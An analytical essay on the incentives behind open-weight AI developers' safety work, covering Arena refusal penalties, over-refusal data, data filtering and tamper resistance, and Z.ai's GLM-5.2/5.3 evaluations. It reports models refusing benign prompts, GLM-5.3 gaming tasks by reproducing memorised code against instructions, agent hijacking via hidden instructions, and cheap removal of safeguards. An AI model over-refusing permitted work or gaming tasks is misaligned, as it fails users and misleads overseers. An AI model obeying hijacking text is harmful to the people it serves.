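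Phrasing mattered here too, with ethical refusals winning more often when they were longer and addressed the particular request. Models tend to refuse on ethical grounds, which voters dislike most. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 70% of refusals rested on ethical grounds and 1% on lack of ability. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ethical share was 92%. A developer could probably reduce the penalty by training its model to say it can't do what users ask, but that would often be a lie.

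### How much rank a refusal costs

Pasch also estimated the effect of an ethical refusal while holding constant the two models, the kind of answer the rival gave and the length of both answers. A refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32. If a tie counts as half a win, each refusal reduces a model's expected wins by about 0.35.

Suppose a model meets an equally good rival 1,000 times. If it never refuses, it can expect 500 wins. If it refuses 50 of the prompts, it loses about 17 of those wins and ends up with 483, or 48.3%. In the formula above, a win rate of 48.3% corresponds to a score 12 points below the rival's. The same arithmetic gives the cost of other refusal rates:

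| Share of prompts the model refuses | Points lost against an equal rival that never refuses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 |
| 2.66% (average in Pasch's data) | 6 |
| 5% | 12 |
| 10% | 24 |

So a model with the average rate of ethical refusals would gain about 6 points if it stopped refusing altogether, which is less than the uncertainty in many scores. According to LLM Reference, a site that tracks model rankings, Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking on 28 October 2026 with 1,527.5 points, plus or minus about 9. Six days earlier, Gemini 4 Argon had been first with 1,517.2. Arena acknowledges this uncertainty by publishing, beside each model's rank, the best and worst ranks consistent with the margins of error.

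Six points can still change a model's rank where many models have similar scores, and a marketing department may care whether its model is third or fifth. But six points won't make a mediocre model a leading one. A smaller developer would usually gain more from improving the answers to the other 97% of prompts.

The estimate has several weaknesses. The votes date from before 2025, and newer models refuse different things. Prompts that lead to refusals may also attract unusual voters, and Pasch's analysis does not rely on random variation as Kireyev's does. LMSYS (2024), the group that started Arena, introduced an option to adjust the ranking for length and formatting, and the site now applies it by default. This makes the default ranking more comparable to Pasch's estimate, which also adjusts for length. In an unadjusted ranking, short refusals would lose somewhat more.

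Smaller developers may depend on permissiveness more than these averages suggest. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used Arena votes to model which prompts people enter and which models they prefer. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which allowed weaker open models to compete for risky prompts. Requiring every developer to apply the same moderation policy could make the market more concentrated in favour of proprietary models.

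This complicates the earlier suggestion that r might fall to zero if a law imposed a measure on all of C's competitors. Users could no longer switch to a more permissive rival, but they could switch to a better model that now refused no more than C's. A follower that attracts users mainly by answering what the leaders won't would still lose customers under such a law. Not every follower attracts users this way, since DeepSeek R1 refused about as much as Claude Sonnet 4 in Nous Research's tests.

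### Tuning a model to the ranking

Developers work to raise their Arena rank, and this can unintentionally make their models refuse less. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticises Arena for letting some developers privately test several versions of a model and then choose which to publish. If voters dislike refusals, a developer that picks the version with the most votes will tend to pick one that refuses less, though its engineers may believe they are simply choosing the better model.

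Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of tuning a model for its ranking. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that the version that reached the top of the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public. By September 2025, LMArena, since renamed Arena, had a policy of listing only generally available models.

Arena disputes the size of the advantage. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it rejects the claim that private testing can add 100 points, and says that figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary assumption. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which fades as new votes come in. Luck alone would give the top scorer among 50 equally good versions roughly that gain. If voters really do like some versions more than others, choosing the best could add more points, and new votes would not remove that gain.

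Even so, 11 points is about what a developer would gain by cutting its refusal rate from 5% to zero. A company can also raise its rank in ways that don't involve safety, but only if it has the resources to build and test many versions. A small institute with the resources for only one version has fewer options, so it may find dropping refusals more tempting.

Arena's overall text score doesn't measure safety separately. A model that refuses to help build a bomb gets no credit unless the person who asked votes for it. Capability indexes such as Epoch AI's don't reward refusals either, because they combine tests of what models can do. Careful refusal training can therefore lower a developer's place in these rankings but is unlikely to raise it.

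Some smaller rankings directly reward permissiveness. The Uncensored General Intelligence leaderboard, a volunteer project on Hugging Face, scores models partly on their willingness to answer. RefusalBench, the test Nous used for Hermes 4, does much the same. Refusal training that lowers a model's Arena score by 6 points could put it near the bottom of such a list. For someone who makes role-play models at home and finds an audience through these lists, the effect on rankings, r, may be most of what matters. Z.ai and Mistral have much less reason to care about these lists.

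### Refusing harmless requests

Much of the penalty for refusals comes from over-refusal, or declining harmless requests. Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only 30% of them. The rest included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of their contests, compared with 7% for refusals of unflagged prompts. Refusals of prompts about illegal activity won 15%.

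In Pasch's data, about 0.8% of all answers were refusals of flagged prompts and about 1.9% were refusals of unflagged ones. At the average loss per refusal, refusals of flagged prompts account for about 2 of the 6 points lost, and refusals of unflagged prompts for about 4.5. The actual loss from refusing flagged prompts is probably a little smaller, since voters minded those refusals less. A developer could therefore recover most of its lost score while still refusing every flagged prompt.

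The tool can miss a dangerous question asked in neutral language, and it flags some violent or sexual fiction that many people would consider acceptable. Refusals of prompts flagged as sexual or violent won only 5% of the time, less often than refusals of unflagged prompts.

Over-refusal also occurs in recent models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these models score almost perfectly on the older tests for it. But when the researchers gave Claude Opus 5 7,664 prompts they had chosen, a separate classifier blocked 794 of them before or during the answer. Outside labels marked 517 of those 794 (65%) as benign. The prompts included benign, controversial and harmful requests collected for a study of refusals, so the rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower.

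A ranking that counted only the refusals a model writes would miss the prompts blocked by the classifier and understate Opus 5's refusal rate by nearly half. Opus 5 itself refused 790 of the 6,870 prompts that the classifier let through, or 11.5%. Counting the blocked prompts as refusals raises the rate to 20.7%, close to the 20.9% for GPT-5 mini, which had no prompts blocked.

If a leading service blocks many harmless requests, a smaller developer can attract its frustrated customers by answering those requests while still refusing the dangerous ones. Hugging Face could have used such a service when closed models refused to help it respond to an attack. A smaller developer that publishes its weights can't attach a classifier to the downloaded copies, so they avoid the classifier's mistaken refusals but also lose its protection.

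It is difficult to train a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones that look dangerous. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes one approach. On harmless prompts, the model earns the average of two scores, one from a downloadable reward model for the quality of its answer and one from GPT-5 mini for not refusing. A developer with a working post-training process could copy this, but it would still need a good collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous. In fields such as biology and hacking, writing those takes an expert.

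### The safety tax

Safety training can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety, a loss called the safety tax. Researchers usually measure it by running the same mathematics, science or programming tests before and after the training. Unlike a refusal, the safety tax affects every user, so even a small one could hurt a developer more than refusing 3% of prompts.

The trade-off between safety and performance has attracted most attention in reasoning models, because safety training can interfere with the long chain of thought that makes them good at hard problems. *Safety Tax*, the paper that named the trade-off, found that safety training made a reasoning model safer but less accurate. Accuracy fell much more when the training examples were short refusals than when they included reasoning. A likely explanation is that a model trained on short refusals learns to cut its thinking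 short on other tasks too.

The reported losses are much smaller for later methods. Training on the reasoned examples in STAR-1 lowered average reasoning scores by only about one point, and *R1-ACT* also reports that its models kept their reasoning ability. A one-point loss may just be noise, since a single extra mistake on a 30-problem mathematics test, for example, lowers the score by more than three points.

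For the refusal training these papers study, a large safety tax mostly reflects a poor method, and better methods are already freely available. A developer that avoids safety training because it expects a large loss in performance may be relying on old results. However, the evidence comes from models much smaller than the leading open-weight ones, and from researchers who would like their own methods to succeed. It also covers only refusal training. Filtering a subject such as virology out of the pretraining data could make a model less useful to legitimate virologists, and a test of school mathematics would not reveal that.

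A cybersecurity test that asks a model to build a working exploit counts a refusal as a failure, so a model that refuses scores the same as one that lacks the skill. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 to refuse CAISI's exploit-building tasks, it would have scored zero on them. A company that trains its model to refuse such tasks can't advertise as much skill at finding software flaws, and it would lose some customers who defend networks as well as some who attack them.

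### Business buyers

Arena voters aren't choosing a model for a business. A bank that offers its customers a chatbot worries about a screenshot of it explaining how to launder money, and may choose a model partly to avoid that. For a developer that sells to such buyers, refusals raise b, and the sales they bring in could outweigh the loss of users they drive away.

Banks dislike over-refusal too. Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of the users who left for good did so after a single failure to make progress. A bank wants a model that answers every question about overdrafts and declines the few questions that would embarrass the bank. That again favours developers with the skill to train precise refusals.

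There is little direct evidence that safety increases sales. The scarcity of uncensored models on OpenRouter and the ethics work of startups with large technology partners both fit the idea, but neither is strong evidence for it.

Many business buyers may also prefer to set the limits themselves. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can add a filter suited to its customers, as can a business that uses Abliteration.ai. Built-in refusals are worth little to such a buyer and may get in the way, but a report on how the model could be misused would still help it decide what to filter. Business buyers also include consumer apps for role-play and companionship, where, according to Kireyev, users most often submit risky content and meet refusals. A developer that sells mainly to those apps has a commercial reason, apart from rankings, to make its models refuse less.

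## Whether removable safeguards make safety work pointless

Developer D, in the invented example from earlier, turns down a free safeguard because it expects other people to remove it. Any developer that publishes its weights could reason in the same way:

1. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.
2. Someone will.
3. So the safeguards do not reduce harm.
4. So a reasonable developer does not pay for them.

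The first two claims are close to true. Removing refusal training is cheap, and Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed it from all 21 open-weight models they tested in *TamperBench*, including five that researchers had specially hardened. Most users couldn't do this themselves, but they can download one of thousands of uncensored models that other people have made. Some people use altered models to do serious harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

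The third claim doesn't follow from these two. Safety work would be pointless only if everyone likely to cause harm used a model with its safeguards removed, and every other kind of safety work were as easy to undo as refusal training.

### Users who keep the default version

Uncensored models account for only about 2% of downloads on Hugging Face, and people who use an open-weight model through a website or an app may never download anything. Most people therefore probably use versions whose refusals nobody has deliberately removed. Those refusals can matter even though a more permissive copy exists, because someone who asks on impulse about suicide methods or how to defraud an employer may not look for another model after a refusal.

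Someone planning a biological attack would probably seek out an uncensored model, and that one person could do more damage than thousands of impulsive fraudsters. The small share of downloads that goes to uncensored models is therefore reassuring about common, limited harms but is very weak evidence about rare catastrophes. A developer worried mainly about catastrophes has a much better case for thinking refusal training is futile.

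People who download a model's weights can't switch off the monitoring on the developer's own hosted service. That monitoring has some value even against determined users, because few people have the hardware to run the largest open-weight models privately. But a user banned from the service can try another host, such as Abliteration.ai.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so removing the refusals is enough to access it. Data filtering is meant to keep the model from learning it at all.

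O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well filtering training data lasts as a safeguard. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and filtered the training text for some of them. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those that looked harmless.

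The filtered models scored much lower on questions about the biology relevant to weapons, and on one of the two question formats they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of it. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training (a step is one update of the weights), over ten times as many as models protected only by post-training.

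Filtering also kept working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopedia text, while the post-training defences quickly failed. This helps hobbyists who might weaken a model's safeguards by accident, because they can't accidentally restore knowledge the model never had.

A developer that can afford to pretrain a model of this size can also afford to filter its data, because the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost roughly $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour.

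*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that the durability of filtering depends heavily on how the developer does it. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases. Restoring the lost knowledge in the largest model took 13 times as much text after removing words and phrases as it did after a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. After removing whole documents, it took only 1.5 times as much as after unlearning. That is far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents, though the two studies used different subjects and compared filtering with different defences.

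Rathi and Radford also found that filtering can make refusal training work better. After the same refusal training, the model trained without the medical words refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. A developer can therefore use both methods, although anyone with the weights can still remove the refusals.

More careful filtering won't stop a model from using information supplied after training. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models scientific abstracts that contained the answers, and the models answered the questions well. Someone who has the right papers, or who connects the model to a search tool, can do the same. That person could also read the papers without the model, so the model may not add much.

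Filtering also works better on some subjects than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best on whole scientific or engineering fields and poorly on narrow topics or on tendencies such as toxicity. They also cite a study that found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering is therefore a fairly good answer to the futility argument about biological weapons, but it may not answer that argument for models that build software exploits.

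### How much resistance is enough

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Researchers working on tamper resistance (how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights) therefore aim only to make removal take a lot of effort.

By that standard, post-training methods have made little progress. Researchers often report that their own defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best defences had held for only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. In a talk a few months earlier, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) put the limit at a few dozen steps, or perhaps a couple of hundred. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

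*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps, as in *Deep Ignorance*, needs only about $50 of computing, provided the attacker already has suitable data.

Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own test of filtering, on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. The team trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models, while performance on other proteins stayed about the same. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model.

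The filtering's effect was also uneven. In the largest model, it clearly worsened predictions about mutations for only one virus family, the retroviruses, and made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza.

Restoring the knowledge cost more in larger models, so filtering may protect very large models better. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, undoing the filtering in a trillion-parameter model would cost around $16,000 to $26,000. This is a guess, because it extends a result from protein models to a language model more than 300 times as large. That price would stop most hobbyists but not a well-funded group, and once one group has restored the knowledge and uploaded the model, everyone else can download it for free.

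O'Brien and colleagues reply that data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing power. The documents they used in their attacks were fairly harmless, yet came from a project that cost more than $200,000, which also paid for test questions. Dangerous material should be harder to collect. This seems plausible for weapons knowledge that few people have written down, but much less so for viral proteins, whose sequences are in public databases. O'Brien and colleagues say the link between the effort of collecting such data and the success of an attack is poorly understood, and Casper and colleagues are also unsure whether data is a bottleneck.

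An attacker may also get around a durable safeguard by using a different model. If one company filters its training data and a rival with an equally capable model doesn't, someone who wants the missing knowledge can use the rival's model. The safeguard may then prevent little harm until most developers of comparable models adopt it.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that it is far too early to dismiss tamper-resistant safeguards, and they call for more investment in them. The improvement from a few hundred steps to 10,000 supports their view, because it came from a change of approach that few researchers had tested at this scale. But removing safeguards still takes so few resources that a developer would be right to doubt that any current safeguard inside a downloadable model can stop a competent and determined attacker.

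### Decisions that nobody downstream can undo

The easier it is to remove safeguards, the more a developer needs to know about a model before publishing it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

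OpenAI had tested gpt-oss with this in mind. It delayed the release in July 2025, fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks, and measured how dangerous the result was. It then published the weights because it judged that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. If OpenAI had withheld the weights, users could not have reversed that decision by altering the model.

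The test was only as strict as the comparison it relied on. Özcan and colleagues call this standard a moving target, because each new release raises the level of danger that the next developer can describe as normal. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. A developer can also apply the futility argument to the release itself, arguing that withholding one model achieves nothing when similar ones are available. This is reasonable when many models at the same level are already available, but it doesn't apply to the first one.

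Developers can also release a model in stages, for instance by giving a small group access before they publish the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. They can then fix some problems while they still control every copy. Or they can keep part of the model on their own servers, although this slows the model down and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part.

Developers of popular open-weight models report little of this work. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families, each from a different organisation. Six described some safety-related selection of training data, though some of these descriptions were about later training, not pretraining. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after deliberate tampering. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may have done work they did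 not mention.

### A developer that wants safeguards to last

D can afford the work, so it isn't unable, and it counts as unwilling only on a strict reading of the definition. Making the safeguard permanent would change D's decision but not C's, because C would still lose users. Futility is therefore best treated as a separate explanation from inability and unwillingness.

In the example, D has to be very pessimistic about durability to refuse a free safeguard. A permanent safeguard would be worth 400 to D, but D values the removable one at only 2.5% of that, or 10. Adding it for free would still cost D 20 in lost users and revenue. If D expected the safeguard to keep 5% of its value, it would be worth 20, and D would accept it for free. To pay full price, D would need to expect it to keep 80%. The amounts are invented, but whenever r is small, a developer must think a safeguard almost worthless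 to refuse it for free. Many developers who doubt that safeguards last may therefore be price-sensitive.

For those who really are in D's position, paying for today's refusal training would change nothing. Research that raises the value of the safeguard would help, such as work on filters that function in many languages or post-training methods that survive attacks by outside teams. Casper and colleagues say that private developers currently have limited incentives to do this research. A small developer would bear the whole cost, while competitors could copy the results. That is probably one reason the incentives are limited, and it is a good argument for public funding.

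Some pessimism may also come from outdated information. A developer that has heard only that refusals are easy to remove may not know that filtering lasts longer, or that it takes under 1% of training compute. Telling developers this would be much cheaper than funding new research.

A developer can't excuse all its missing safety work by saying that safeguards can be removed. Someone who strips a model's refusals does not undo the tests its developer ran before release, or the monitoring on the developer's own website. A company that calls safeguards futile but also skips testing and monitoring must have another reason for skipping them.

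### Who makes the argument

A developer has some motive to say that safeguards are futile, because that sounds better than saying that its users dislike them. Outsiders may also attribute the belief to developers that have never expressed it. Casper and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that safeguards for open models will only ever resist some degree of tampering, so work on them may be risky and bring limited reward. But they are describing the position of researchers, and they still think the work is worthwhile. They suggest that developers may report so little because they do not use the methods, do not document them, or lack methods that work. Only the last explanation resembles the claim that safeguards are futile, and it concerns present methods, which could improve.

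Developers' actions are better evidence of their views than what others say on their behalf. Alibaba trains Qwen to refuse harmful requests, although other people often remove those refusals. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 partly to strengthen controls that it must have known others could remove. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two biological models with public weights, left many viral sequences out of the training data, as Maiwald and colleagues note. These developers may have acted partly to protect their reputations or satisfy regulators, but they evidently thought removable safeguards were worth some effort.

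## What differences between developers show

If lack of money were the main reason for missing safety work, richer developers should do more of it, and a developer should do more after it becomes richer. The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, allows a rough check. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in six areas, and the institute averaged them on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

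The table sets the scores beside a rough sign of each company's means, from its accounts or a funding round it announced.

| Company | Score | Grade | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Raised $30 billion in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Announced a round of about $110 billion in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Its owner, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024 |
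| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Revenue of $165 billion in 2024 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Revenue of $105 million in 2025 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | Alibaba had revenue of about $137 billion in the year to March 2025 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | Raised $20 billion in January 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | A Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, set it up and paid for it |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 |

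The last column mixes a year's sales with single investments, and some of the figures are old, but the differences are so large that this hardly matters. Alibaba's revenue is more than a thousand times Z.ai's, but their scores are almost identical. xAI raised about 190 times as much in one month as Z.ai earned in a year, but scored lower than Z.ai. Meta scored half as high as Anthropic, a far smaller company.

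A good grade could still require money, even if money isn't enough. The four companies that scored above 1 all have billions of dollars. The index covers nine companies, and only Z.ai has clearly modest revenue, which is too little evidence to rule this out.

### Companies that became richer

Changes over time are more informative. Several of the nine developers became much richer between the previous edition, in winter 2025, and this one. Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and its grade fell from D to D-. xAI raised its $20 billion the same month, and its grade fell from D to F and its rank from fourth to seventh. Anthropic and OpenAI announced even larger rounds in February, but Anthropic's grade stayed at C+ and OpenAI's fell from C+ to C.

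Each of these grades is weak evidence on its own. The institute added two indicators and one panel member, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so Z.ai had only five months to hire staff with its new money. But if companies get low grades because they can't afford safety work, their grades should improve when they become richer, and neither Z.ai's nor xAI's did.

Some of the measures the reviewers found missing would have required little more than staff time. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a full safety framework, and the three Chinese companies had no clear channel for employees to report safety concerns. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative, and they described leaving existential safety to government guidance as "complete passivity".

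xAI is the harder case to excuse. The index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team", no published data on whether its models can do AI research, and no procedure that connects a bad test result to a decision about release. A company that can raise $20 billion can hire a safety team, so inability is a poor explanation. The index does not show whether xAI would hire one if somebody else paid, which is what would separate a price-sensitive company from an unwilling one.

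For Mistral, the reviewers pointed to the leadership, which they said "consistently downplays" the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismisses them. If the leaders mean it, their b in the decision rule is small, because they see little harm to prevent. Mistral does not seem to lack the skill. It recently released Shieldstral, a small downloadable classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Mistral claims that Shieldstral matches models seven times its size. Businesses can use such a tool to set their own limits, so Mistral had a commercial reason to build it. It doesn't have that reason to publish tests of whether its models could help to make weapons.

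Rich, leading developers have also cut back. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach dangerous limits, and some of them cited what competitors might do. They did this because they were worried about rivals, not because they lacked the money to keep the pledges.

### What the grades leave out

The institute relies mainly on what companies disclose, and it admits that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. Only five of the nine companies answered its 35-question survey. The four that didn't (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) got the four lowest scores. Their scores are low partly because they didn't answer, since answering is itself one of the 37 indicators and the survey lets companies describe work that outsiders can't see. But answering a survey takes about as little effort as any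 safety work, and xAI had answered it in every earlier edition.

The grades for "current harms" depend less on disclosure, because they include how models perform on safety benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C-, better than Meta's D-, so Z.ai's and Alibaba's models apparently behave better than their documents suggest. xAI and Mistral got an F in this area too, so poor disclosure can't fully explain their low grades.

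A company's score on the index also depends partly on its opinions. One indicator is whether the company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and one of the six areas is existential safety, in which no company did well. A company that thinks such risks are remote will lose points for saying so. Mistral would still score poorly without these items, because it got an F in five of the six areas.

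The index's biggest limit is its choice of companies. The institute picked them largely from Arena's ranking of capable models, so none of the nine is as small as a startup with $655,000 a year. The index is evidence that inability doesn't explain why well-funded followers do less safety work, but it provides almost no evidence about other developers.

### Small developers that do the work

A few developers with smaller budgets publish a good deal of safety work. The Allen Institute for AI, which trains the Olmo models, described its post-training method in *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). Of roughly 939,000 training prompts in the main stage, about 111,000 concerned safety or when not to comply, and anyone can download them. Many came from a collection the institute built, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous, to teach models not to refuse everything. The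 institute also released WildGuard, a model that detects harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals.

The institute has substantial funding. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million for open models, which is more than Z.ai earned that year but less than a hundredth of xAI's funding round. Its incentives are also unusual. It can publish a safety dataset as a research result, so b is high, and it has no large chatbot business that refusals could damage, so r is low.

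Two technical universities and the national supercomputing centre developed Apertus, Switzerland's national model. They removed personal data and toxic text from its training data, and excluded websites whose owners had opted out, even if they did so after the text was collected. This safety work is aimed at privacy, copyright and European law. A publicly funded model that used people's data against their wishes would embarrass the institutions that paid for it, whereas refusing too many user requests would do them little harm.

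IBM is a large company, but its Granite models are small and it sells them to businesses. It publishes Granite Guardian, a family of models that check prompts and answers for risks. It has also had the management system behind Granite certified under an international AI standard, and has offered up to $100,000 for reports of flaws in the models. Corporate buyers ask for certificates, so IBM likely does this work to help sell the models.

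These three developers are not a representative sample, since they are known for safety work partly because they publish it. They do show that a developer well behind the frontier can do refusal training, filtering and risk detection when it has a reason to. The reasons differ (research, public accountability and corporate customers), but each raises b or lowers r, and none makes the work cheaper. Their best-known safety work is also of the cheaper kinds, so it is not evidence that a small institute could pay for an uplift trial with 150 volunteers.

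### Two evaluations of GLM-5.2

Z.ai can be examined more closely because outsiders tested two of its models within a few months. It released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, finding that the model refused most malicious hacking requests. The nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2, and its result sounds much worse. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

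The two evaluations used different kinds of requests. GLM-5.2 mostly refused CAISI's requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, which CAISI included because many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses. The model refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks, which stated no such purpose. The two evaluations' results on hacking therefore agree when similar tasks are compared.

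The two results are harder to reconcile on biology. In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 did not answer every sensitive question. SaferAI's tasks also have legitimate uses, so the model was probably less likely to refuse them. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct, so neither result shows how much the model would help an attacker.

A model that refuses too often can cause trouble, as can one that never refuses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete its hacking benchmark, and a security team would have had the same difficulty. Anthropic and Z.ai made opposite choices about which customers to disappoint, and Z.ai's choice is at least compatible with wanting to serve security teams.

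Another part of CAISI's assessment helps separate ability from incentive. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something like an email so that a model working for the recipient obeys the attacker instead. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. The model also resisted attacks that software had tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models.

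GLM-5.2 did well on resisting hijacking, where the victim is usually Z.ai's customer, and badly on exploits, where the victim is usually a stranger. The decision rule predicts this pattern for a competent developer with ordinary commercial motives. However, this is only one comparison, and the resistance to hijacking may have come partly from training the model to follow its user's instructions closely, without anyone at Z.ai treating it as safety work.

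### Holding back GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before releasing the weights. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

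Z.ai had not become noticeably richer since June. A Bloomberg analyst quoted in the same article called its commercial footing "completely unsustainable" and expected its losses to grow. The biggest change was in the model. In Z.ai's own tests on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building working exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. Kimi K3, the leading open-weight rival, scored 32.2%. So one explanation is that Z.ai does more safety work when it sees more danger, and that it had not been worried about GLM-5.2.

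There are other explanations. CAISI and SaferAI had both recently criticised the earlier model's safeguards. Axios reported that the Trump administration seemed to be considering rules for open models. Saying that a model is almost too good at hacking to release also advertises it. On the same day, Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 software flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan other projects for free. All of these motives may have contributed, and nothing public shows how much each mattered.

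The delay also cost Z.ai little revenue. As *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out, customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's subscriptions and programming interface, so only people who wanted to run the model themselves had to wait. If anything, such a delay sends a few impatient users to the paid service. The company kept the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. While the main model's weights were still pending, Z.ai published those of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters.

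Z.ai said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests while allowing legitimate defensive testing. It released the full weights after the evaluation. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, then tested the released model on 13 simulated attacks. Each attack had several stages, such as getting into a protected service and then moving across a network. GLM-5.3 completed three of the attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and it refused none of the offensive tasks.

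Like GLM-5.2, the model has some safeguards, since Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic had to use simple techniques to bypass them. Most likely, both models usually refuse openly malicious requests but carry out an attack that looks like a security exercise. Two weeks of work did not change that. Z.ai may have tried and failed, since it is difficult to tell a real attack from an exercise. Or it may not have tried, because a model that refused exercises would be less useful to the defenders Z.ai hoped to attract.

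The model card for *GLM-5.3* gives results for 16 benchmarks, with notes on the settings and time limits for most of them and on how Z.ai kept the model from cheating. It contains no results on refusals or safeguards. Z.ai had reported none for GLM-5.2 either, but this time it had publicly said it was spending two weeks on a safety evaluation, so it presumably had some results, and publishing a summary of them would have taken an afternoon.

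A lack of money or staff doesn't explain that omission. Z.ai may have thought the results would help attackers or look bad beside its competitors' results. Perhaps nobody outside the company could insist. Z.ai didn't answer TechCrunch's questions about GLM-5.2, and it didn't initially respond to a request for comment on Irregular's study.

Z.ai also put considerable effort into a problem that resembles a safety issue but affects its product. During training, models often find ways to earn a reward without doing the task. The company studied this and tried to prevent it, but did not fully succeed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, in separate tests, found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. So a failed test doesn't prove that the developer made no effort, even where it had a commercial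 reason to try.

### Political refusals and dangerous ones

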